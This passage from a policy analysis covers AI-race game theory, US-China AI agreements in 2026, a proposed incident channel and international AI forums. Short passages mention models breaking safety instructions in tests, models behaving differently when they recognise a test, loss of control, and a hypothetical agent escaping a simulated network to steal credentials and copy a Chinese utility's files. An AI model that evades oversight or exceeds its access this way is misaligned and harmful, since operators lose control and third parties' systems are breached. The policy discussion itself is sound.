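How much trust a country needs, however, depends on both the risk of disaster and how bad losing would be. In the essay's example, disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and losing is as bad as winning is good. At an 11% risk of disaster, a country would have to be about 90% sure that its rival would pause before it was worth pausing itself. At 15% it would have to be 63% sure, and at 20% only 44%. If losing were three times as bad, the 44% would rise to 62%. A race can therefore meet the definition of a stag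 hunt long before either government trusts the other enough to stop.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes the opposite, that once a race is under way, the prospect of a bigger catastrophe does not slow it. Suppose deploying AGI costs 10, the prize is 40, and there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe in which each country loses 200. The country that deploys first expects 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 200 − 10, or −18. The country that waits while its rival deploys expects −40, because it faces the same risk with no chance of the prize, so deploying is better by 22. If each country would lose 400 in the catastrophe, the figures would be −58 and −80, and the difference would still be 22.

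The disagreement comes from different assumptions about the rival. Tan assumes that the rival will deploy, so waiting prevents nothing. Roussel and colleagues assume that both sides can stop, which would remove the danger. An agreement is useful if it moves governments from the first situation to the second, which it can do only if each government believes its rival will match its restraint.

Tan's result also depends on everyone sharing the loss equally. In *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier model of an AI race, the risk falls on the careless developer alone. Tan proposes using legal liability to shift some of the risk onto the careless developer, and sharing the prize to weaken the incentive to be first. With the numbers above, giving the runner-up about 44% of the prize would remove the cases in which a country deploys at an expected loss just to beat its rival.

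A developer that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has even more reason to race. If it thinks its system is ten percentage points less likely than the rival's to cause the catastrophe costing 200, deploying first seems to reduce the expected loss by 20. That is more than the deployment cost of 10, so the developer would deploy even without a prize. Two developers can each believe this about the other, but at least one of them must be wrong.

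People do not always behave like the players in these models. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), people and frontier language models played a race game in which an unsafe move advances a company by 1.5 steps and a safe one by 1. The people's strategies varied more than the models', which were more extreme. Role-playing exercises give some support to the case for agreement. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that good outcomes almost always required coordination between competing companies or nations. These exercises reflect their designers' and players' assumptions, so they are weaker evidence than a record of real agreements would be.

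### Gains measured against a rival

The discussion so far assumes that each country cares only about its own payoff. Governments that fear each other also care about relative gains, so one may reject a deal that benefits both if its rival would gain more. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses this as a country's own capability minus ψ times its rival's capability, where ψ is a rivalry coefficient.

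Suppose joint research would add 10 units to American capability and 14 to Chinese capability. If each country subtracts half of its rival's gain from its own (ψ = 0.5), the United States values the deal at 10 − 7 = 3 and China values it at 14 − 5 = 9, so both sign. If each subtracts all of its rival's gain (ψ = 1), the United States values the deal at 10 − 14 = −4 and refuses. The paper concludes that any country that pauses alone loses security, which pushes every country to spend too little on safety. This conclusion is partly a result of the formula, which has no term for a disaster that harms both countries.

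Relative gains are a smaller obstacle to balanced restraint. If both countries gave up 5 units, neither would fall behind even at ψ = 1, and any reduction in shared danger would be a net benefit. But it is hard to decide what counts as balanced. An equal percentage cut in compute would take far more chips from the United States, while a pause in new models could give China time to catch up. The leading country may avoid joint safety research out of the same worry, that it would help its rival more than itself (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*).

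An unequal bargain can work if the side that gives up more gets something else in return. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. Whether each side has reason to keep such a pact depends on how far ahead the leader is.

### Companies as players at home

Governments that negotiate with each other also have to bargain with the domestic groups whose support they need. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described this as a two-level game. The agreements a government's domestic groups would accept make up its "win-set", and governments can strike a lasting deal only where their win-sets overlap.

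American companies shrank Washington's win-set, the range of agreements it could accept at home, when they got the review period in the draft executive order cut from 90 days to 30. If China would sign only an agreement requiring a review of at least 45 days, Washington could have accepted it under the first draft but not under the final order.

A small win-set, the range of deals that would be accepted at home, can help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that nobody at home would accept more. But it also makes failure more likely. Putnam distinguished deliberate cheating from involuntary defection, in which a government signs sincerely and then cannot deliver. An American promise that relied on the voluntary White House Accord would carry this risk. Chinese companies, which the state directs more closely, probably have less power to block a deal.

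Elections also affect the domestic game. Roussel and colleagues note that because the United States elects a president every four years, a party may favour short-term policies over the country's long-term interest, which means a lower d in the repeated game.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that companies can also widen the range of possible deals, in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and firms that would enforce standards for distinguishing military from civilian AI. Firms might join to win government contracts, keep access to valuable markets and get public help with compliance costs. The argument is plausible for companies that already sell to governments, but weaker for developers of open-weight models, who cannot control how others use them.

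### Could one side win decisively?

The size of the winner's prize matters in almost every model above, and experts disagree about it. Those who expect a decisive winner argue that if AI systems that do AI research speed up their own improvement, a lead of a few months could keep growing until the leader has overwhelming economic and military power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, concluded in 2024 that arms control would be very unstable in a close race, because either side could break out of an agreement and win.

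If he is right, the loser has reason to act before the race ends. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for dominance, and they think the threat of sabotage could deter such bids, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat of sabotage is not credible, partly because there are limits to what either country could hit without nuclear weapons.

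In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon doubts that a decisive victory is possible. He argues that AGI would neither let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike nor give it a perfect defence. The attacker could not test such a plan realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep their controls off computer networks. A country far ahead in AI still could not safely invade a nuclear power.

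This is a strong argument against conquest, but it does not rule out lasting economic dominance. Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to neutralise its nuclear weapons may still attack.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists seven things the United States would have to do in an attempt to win: keep its lead, overcome technical limits, keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists, avoid war, retain control of its AI, turn its lead into a decisive advantage, and prevent an authoritarian seizure of power at home. If each had an independent 80% chance of success, the chance of achieving all seven would be about 21%.

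Barnett and Scher consider loss of control the default outcome if developers soon build AI far beyond human ability. Most evidence is less conclusive. Models have broken safety instructions in laboratory tests, but no one has observed the kind of system Barnett and Scher fear. Many researchers still take the danger seriously. In a survey cited by Roussel and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, put the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction at 10% or more.

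The two beliefs are compatible. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that anyone who expects AI to bring a decisive military advantage should also expect a race to raise the risks of war and loss of control. Combining the two beliefs gives four situations:

| | Loss of control seems a minor risk | Loss of control seems a major risk |
|---|---|---|
| **One side could win decisively** | Prisoner's dilemma that may end soon; racing or sabotage | Stag hunt; stopping together is best, but each side needs great confidence in the other |
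| **No side could win decisively** | Long competition; repeated dealings can support limited agreements | Strongest case for shared limits, since cheating gains little |

The gain from cheating depends on the subject of the agreement, so no single game fits all of AI. An agreement between the United States and China to stop their models from helping terrorists make a pathogen would be close to a stag hunt, because neither country would gain much by breaking it and both would be exposed to the resulting outbreak. A limit on the pace of frontier development is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, as long as governments value being ahead more than they fear losing control of AI.

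The close contest between American and Chinese models is evidence against a decisive winner, because a large American advantage in compute has so far produced a lead of only months. However, Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to race is strongest when rivals are nearly equal. A limit on pace would therefore need good verification, even if inspectors could not catch every breach. Suppose they could rule out the largest violations, so that hidden cheating earned 3.5 instead of 5. If cheating still went unnoticed for four rounds, the weight each country would have to put on the next round for cooperation to pay would fall from 0.84 to 0.67.

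## What have the United States and China agreed so far?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had each published three points of agreement on AI: people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, officials should hold a dialogue on AI, and the two governments should have a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. A fourth point, on human involvement in other military decisions, rests on a television interview with the American Treasury secretary. None of these points limits what a company may build.

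### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima

In November 2023, the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on frontier AI endorsed by 28 countries and the European Union at Bletchley Park in England. The signatories acknowledged that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They promised further cooperation but set no rules. Later that month, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should hold formal talks on AI.

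American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, call the results modest. Part of the problem was who attended. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, White House and State Department technology officials led the American side, while the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls this a mismatch because American technical experts faced Chinese diplomats.

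Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw the talks as one way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised discussion of security risks.

Biden and Xi went further in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The commitment covers the decision to launch, but not the software that detects incoming missiles or advises commanders, and neither side can check that the other is complying. The promise was also easy to make, since neither government wants a machine to start a nuclear war.

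The Geneva talks lapsed when the American administration changed. Asia Society attributes the lapse mainly to how Washington had staffed the talks. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), someone who urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue recalls that the team showed little interest.

### Three summits in 2026

Anthropic's Mythos model, which led to the American executive order in June, also revived the talks with China. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, officials quietly discussed an emergency channel for AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that, after the summit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the leaders had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent instead described a "protocol", intended particularly to keep powerful models away from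 non-state actors. According to Telegraph India's *White House fact sheet on Donald Trump’s China visit highlights Iran deal*, the White House's written summary covered aircraft, farm goods and rare earths, but not AI.

Expectations for the first session were low. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, thought the two sides might agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. The United States and China held the session in September during trade talks in the United States, according to the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

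Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September produced the clearest written agreement so far. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits", with another exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese account in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) is almost identical but refers to AI rather than SI.

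The two governments had a small dispute over which term to use. The White House said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence". According to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*, China replied that it respected the American wording and that everyone could discuss the matter further as the technology developed.

Trump played down the agreement almost immediately, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main forum, rather than the bilateral dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

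The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua reports this as Xi's remark, but says both sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship in general. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* noted that Washington had not published its own account by the following day.

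| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Spoken: Bessent describes a "protocol" to keep models from non-state actors | Spoken: a foreign ministry briefing announces an intergovernmental dialogue |
| Washington, September | Written: a dialogue, an incident channel and the term "super intelligence" | Written: a dialogue and an incident channel, still called "AI"; also a planned memorandum on military crisis communications |
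| Shenzhen, November | Spoken: Bessent describes an agreement on military AI; Trump mentions "joint guardrails" | Written: Xi calls for AI to stay under human control |

### The military promise on television

Bessent described the fourth point to CNBC on 20 November. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he gives two versions of it: that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The first version would cover a ship's automatic defences against missiles, which the second might leave out, along with most drones. "Involved" could also mean anything from choosing each target to just switching the system on.

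No written statement released after the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. Udinmwen (2026) adds in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. Xi's published remark about human control is consistent with Bessent's account, but it does not mention the armed forces.

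*Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but also that "whoever wins SI wins". American military plans are also continuing, and in September the Pentagon announced a new command for autonomous warfare. For now, the military point is best treated as weaker than the Lima statement, because it is an American description of a conversation.

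### Did the November session take place?

It is unclear whether the dialogue met again in November as promised. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reported that both sides had confirmed a session for 27 November, but there is no confirmed account of the meeting or who attended. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who chaired the September session, would have been the obvious choices to lead it. The governments could also count the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange, and The Korea Times understood the White House's wording to mean the summit.

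By contrast, a new working group on agriculture met in Beijing on 23–24 November, and China's commerce ministry announced the meeting the next day, Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola* reports.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit near Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trade may displace AI on the agenda, because their tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027.

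### Hotlines that nobody answered

The incident channel will join several older hotlines between the two countries, which have often failed during crises. The presidents agreed to a direct line in 1998. A year later, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, and President Clinton needed about a week to reach President Jiang Zemin by telephone. In April 2001, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on the island of Hainan. American diplomats spent hours looking for a Chinese official who would take their calls.

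The two defence ministries agreed to set up their own telephone line in 2008. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence ministers and China declined. Its defence ministry said the shooting had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. China had also cancelled several regular military talks in August 2022, in protest at House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

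The equipment worked in these cases. Chinese officials may have needed time to agree on a position before anyone could speak for the government, and in 2023 they also refused the call as a protest. A new line for AI incidents will have the same weakness unless both sides treat answering it as routine rather than as a concession.

Some calls have succeeded. In October 2020 the top American general, Mark Milley, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, because intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an American attack. Milley assured him that none was coming. This call was easier than one made after a collision or a bombing, because the two men already knew each other and neither government had a public grievance to defend that day.

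### What the new channel would have to settle

The published texts don't settle practical details, such as what counts as an "incident". Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether the term means a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. Criminals and spies attack computer networks every day, so a low reporting threshold would give officials more reports than they could handle. A high threshold could exclude important cases, as California's did with the Hugging Face break-in.

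A workable definition of a reportable incident could depend on the risk of misunderstanding instead of the amount of damage. Governments might report any case in which an AI system acts outside its operator's control, crosses a border and reaches a network in a way that the other side could reasonably mistake for an attack by a foreign state. Thefts of model weights could form a separate category, since the danger comes from what the thief does with them later.

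It is also unclear who would staff the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on this. Bessent and He lead the dialogue, and both can reach their presidents quickly, but neither the Treasury nor a trade delegation can analyse a break-in at a power company. 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* reports that when a reporter asked in October when the dialogue would meet, China's foreign ministry referred the question to the "competent department" without naming it.

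Another risk of running the channel through the trade talks is that China could stop answering AI alerts during a dispute over tariffs or American chip controls, as it has suspended military contacts over Taiwan. A permanent office on each side, with technical staff on duty at all hours, would be harder to use as leverage and more likely than the Geneva talks were to survive a change of president.

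Governments must then decide what to tell each other. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the notifications each side would give are unclear. According to EconoTimes, Bessent wants either side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. A useful first message could be short:

- when the activity began and which systems it reached;
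- the network addresses and accounts that the agent used;
- whether it is still running, and who can stop it;
- what the sender does not yet know.

Written messages would suit this better than telephone calls. The Cold War line between Washington and Moscow, nicknamed the "red telephone", began in 1963 as a pair of teleprinters, which gave each side an exact text and time to translate it. The list above leaves out how the model works and how its developer tests it, details that Washington would be reluctant to reveal.

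### Telling an accident from an attack

A runaway AI agent and a team of state hackers can leave the same traces, such as the use of stolen passwords and of servers rented from an American cloud company. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, says that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

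A denial is little use, because a guilty government would deny the attack too. Actions that would cost an attacker something are better evidence. Suppose Chinese investigators think there is a 50% chance that an intrusion is deliberate. Suppose also that an innocent American government would have the agent shut down and hand over the stolen passwords within two hours in 90% of cases, while an attacker, who would lose valuable access, would do so in only 20%. If the shutdown comes in time, the chance of an attack falls to

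(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9), or about 18%.

If two hours pass without a shutdown, it rises to about 89%. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why speed matters. A slow response to a real accident would look like guilt, even if the delay happened only because nobody had answered.

### One intrusion, hour by hour

Suppose an American company leaves an agent running overnight to look for flaws in a simulated network. The agent finds a way onto the internet and uses a stolen password to enter the systems of a Chinese electricity company. It copies files describing the controls of several substations but switches nothing off. The Chinese company's staff notice at three o'clock on a Saturday afternoon in winter, when it is two in the morning in Washington.

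As things stand, the American developer might not know that anything was wrong, and even if it did, it would probably have no duty to tell any American authority. Chinese officials could therefore ask about an attack the American government had not heard about, and its truthful answer that it didn't know would sound evasive.

Even the government of Australia, a US ally, learned only in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its data portals in June, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

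With a working channel, the Chinese duty officer sends a written alert at half past three with the server's address and the time of the first login. The American officer acknowledges it within 15 minutes and contacts the cloud company, which identifies its customer. At half past four the developer stops the agent. The US government reports the exact time of the shutdown and lists the passwords the agent used. Chinese engineers can confirm for themselves that the traffic stopped at that minute, and can change the passwords.

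Over the next few days, the developer could supply parts of its logs showing the agent's original task. These would help, but a state could forge them, so the shutdown would remain the better evidence. China would also have to trust that nobody in Washington had kept the substation files, because an American promise to delete them would be almost impossible to check.

This timetable depends on US domestic rules as much as on the agreement with China. US officials could answer within the hour only if developers and cloud companies kept someone on call and had to respond, which the voluntary arrangements in Washington do not guarantee.

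The reverse case could be harder. Suppose a criminal in a third country uses a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American hospital. Beijing could truthfully say that the model was Chinese but that the Chinese government had not launched the attack and had no way to stop it. A channel for warnings about each side's own models would help little, because the developer would have no logs of the attack. American officials might also not believe Beijing, since Bessent told CNBC that any AI attack comes from "the Chinese models".

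### Do talks build habits or replace commitments?

Supporters of the dialogue think modest talks can lead to further cooperation. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution proposes "selective sharing", which could begin with incidents that are already public and expand from there. He thinks an official dialogue is important because Chinese participants need approval from the top to engage. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment would start with technical exchanges, for example on how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Neither side would have to accept binding limits for these exchanges.

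Sceptics see a show of friendship that does not change the rivalry. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told Bloomberg that the Shenzhen summit would not change America's decision to compete with China. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. On this view, leaders can point to a dialogue when asked what they are doing about dangerous AI, which reduces the pressure for real limits.

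Three years of contact between the United States and China have produced one specific rule, on nuclear weapons. The first dialogue collapsed after a single meeting, too soon for the two governments to form habits of working together. There is little sign that firmer commitments were available, so the talks probably did not take their place. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at the same Brookings event that arms control was the wrong framework for now, partly because the two countries lack the data and see the risks differently.

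The case for talks is strongest for the incident channel. Neither country gains from mistaking an accident for an attack, so each has its own reason to keep the channel working. There is no comparable reason to expect the dialogue to lead to limits on frontier models. Trump rejected such limits in the same week that he agreed to the dialogue.

His willingness to talk may not last either. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him room to approve the discussions. But by October the best Chinese models were only about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures in China Daily. If that confidence fades, the dialogue might too, unless officials below the two presidents have made it part of their routine work by then.

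## What can Europe and the international forums add?

The talks between the United States and China leave out most governments whose citizens use AI, including every European government. Those governments participate in several international forums, which have produced shared research, common testing methods and voluntary reports from companies. None of the forums limits what a frontier company may train or release. What each can achieve depends largely on whether the United States and China both take part.

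### Forums that include both powers

The series of AI summits that began at Bletchley in 2023 continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and Geneva will host the next in 2027. CERRE notes that the official theme moved from "safety" to "action" and then to "impact". Shamir and Khullar also see a turn away from safety after the 2024 Seoul summit, where leading companies made voluntary safety commitments (*The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, 2025).

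At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, 60 countries, including China, signed a non-binding declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain declined to sign, according to eWeek's *US and UK Decline 'Inclusive and Sustainable' Paris AI Summit Declaration*. Vice President JD Vance criticised Europe's "excessive regulation" at the summit and warned against working with authoritarian governments.

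The series' most lasting product is the International AI Safety Report, a scientific report chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to its *Second Key Update* (2025), the report's advisers come from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The advisers endorse no particular policy.

The United Nations has the widest membership. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, was the first AI forum to seat all 193 member states together. Companies and researchers also attended. Tanner and colleagues report that the organisers received over 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help for countries to develop and use AI themselves) first, while most other groups put safety first. A UN majority is therefore more likely to ask for access to powerful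 AI than for limits on it.

The UN's scientific panel presented its first report in Geneva, but its co-chairs made no policy recommendations, to avoid politicising the evidence. The panel has a three-year mandate, while the UN's dialogue on AI governance has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

The G20 is small enough to negotiate in detail and includes the United States, China and the EU. It works by consensus (The Next Web, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*), so any member can block a text. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) examined 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found no language of race or rivalry in their passages on AI. This is weak evidence of cooperation, because governments can avoid such language without committing to work together.

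The G20's position on AI also changes with its host. The United States stayed away from the 2025 summit in Johannesburg and did not join its declaration, which called for "human-centered" AI, according to Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. In September 2026, the United States, as host, won unanimous support for its own guidelines, including from China and Russia, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*.

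*The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026) says governments should apply existing rules for each sector and write new ones only for "novel considerations" that current law cannot handle. It says they should also consider what is lost by delaying a technology. The principles are not binding and do not mention AI by name.

### Groups without China

The G7 is a group of seven rich democracies and the EU. Its Hiroshima process, which began in 2023, produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, and companies can publish reports on how they follow it. Ministers updated the reporting framework in May 2026. The leaders' texts from the summit in Évian, France, a month later did not mention the process, but the leaders did agree on measures to protect children, including chatbots that adapt to a user's age. The heads of several AI companies joined the leaders for lunch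 at the summit, and The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* describes what two of the companies wanted.

G7 governments mostly keep their promises on AI. The G7 Research Group (2026) at the University of Toronto puts compliance at 74% overall, and at 91% for the AI, quantum and digital commitments of 2025. But at the 2025 summit the governments mainly promised to speed up the use of AI, which they wanted to do anyway, so the score is weak evidence about whether they would keep a promise to restrain their own companies.

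The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the most technical of the forums. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. At a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, the network changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and Britain became its coordinator, according to the British government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

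The network's first joint test shows why such work is useful. In October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on three public benchmarks covering mathematics, reading and general knowledge in several languages. SG AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* reports that each team recorded its choices, such as how much randomness to allow in the answers and how long they could be. These choices can change a model's score, so two governments may disagree about a model merely because they ran the test differently.

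A second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, 2025) lists nine participants, and the United States is not among them. A third exercise tested AI agents for data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity risks.

In 2026 the network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance is voluntary and covers how to choose a benchmark, keep results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and log what happened. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises it.

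China is not a member of the network. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology launched its own initiative to pool testing methods and benchmarks, Tanner and colleagues report. American and Chinese testers could therefore end up with separate methods. Scott Bessent said in November that the two governments would work on sharing ways to test advanced systems, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The network's guidance would be a ready starting point for that work.

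The only binding treaty to come from these efforts is the Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the EU. The EU, Britain and the United States signed the convention on the first day. It requires states to assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

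However, the treaty would do little to restrain a frontier company. It binds only states that ratify it, and each state can choose to apply the treaty's duties directly to private companies or to deal with them through "other appropriate measures". States do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security.

The United States launched Pax Silica, an initiative on supply chains for chips, minerals and AI, in December 2025. The EU joined in June 2026 with nine countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, bringing the total to 24 signatories. The founding declaration is not binding. According to Tanner and colleagues, the initiative's first concrete project is a planned system to speed up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports.

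On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan and India, went further in the San Francisco Declaration, agreeing to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) lists five proposed working groups, including one on security and resilience. The EU was not among the first signatories. The European Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands were due to sign a week later, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), but it is unclear whether they did.

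China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed "closed, exclusive groupings", in VOA's paraphrase.

### China's alternative

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has 29 founding members, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Laos. Under its founding agreement of 16 July 2026, it will be an independent intergovernmental body, headquartered in Shanghai, that aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The next day, President Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026).

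Experts at a Brookings discussion in July noted that no Western country and few African ones had joined the organisation, and one view was that it was more about appearances than clear commitments. They thought China had so far helped other countries more by publishing open-weight models. But the offer of training matches what governments asked for at the UN, which is a reason not to dismiss it.

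Countries do not always have to choose a side. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States in December 2026. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

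- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet near Miami in December. Andy Burnham hopes for agreement at the Manchester summit, which IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* dates to 27–28 November 2027. But he has told MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards.

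That remark comes from Politico's reporting, which enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* summarises. Some British officials imagine two stages. Governments would first back technical standards that AI companies could largely supervise themselves. A formal global agreement on regulation would come later, and the United States, China or both would probably resist it. Someone familiar with the discussions said something like a "coalition of the willing" was needed. Nobody expects a separate session on AI in Miami.

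Starting with standards is sensible. The Carolina Principles support international standards and allow new rules for new problems, and an AI agent that escapes its operator's control is a new problem. Britain could also supply the common testing method that the White House Accord lacks. If the signatories adopted a British-led standard, their outside audits would become comparable without any new American law.

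China may be harder to persuade. Burnham told the UN in September that Britain would be an "honest broker" and cited the small working groups the G20 set up during the 2008 financial crisis, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026). But in the same week he announced a partnership with the Pentagon on military AI. Britain then signed the San Francisco Declaration two weeks before he proposed the Compact.

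Britain's access to models is also uncertain. The AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos in April, but Anthropic later withheld its latest model from the institute, according to reports cited in The Business Times' *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*. A standard for independent checks would be of little use if companies could refuse them.

| Forum | Members | Role of companies | Binding force | One result |
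|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Vary; include the US, China and European states | Attend and make promises | None | International AI Safety Report |
| UN panel and dialogue | 40 experts; all 193 UN members | Attend the dialogue | None | The panel's first report |
| G20 | Major economies, including the US, China and the EU | Executives address ministers | None | Carolina Principles |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Seven rich democracies and the EU | Report on their own conduct | None | A common reporting framework |
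| Network of testing institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Attend some meetings | None | Three joint tests and shared guidance |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify, and the EU if it does | Each state decides how to cover them | Binding on parties | A treaty text |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories, including the US and the EU | Invited to cooperate on supply chains | None | A planned shipping pilot in Panama |
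| WAICO | 29 founding states, including China and Russia | Not members | No limits on AI so far | A founding agreement |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed for the G20 | Asked to be open and accept evaluation | Not yet decided | Four proposed guardrails |

### Europe's leverage and its dependence

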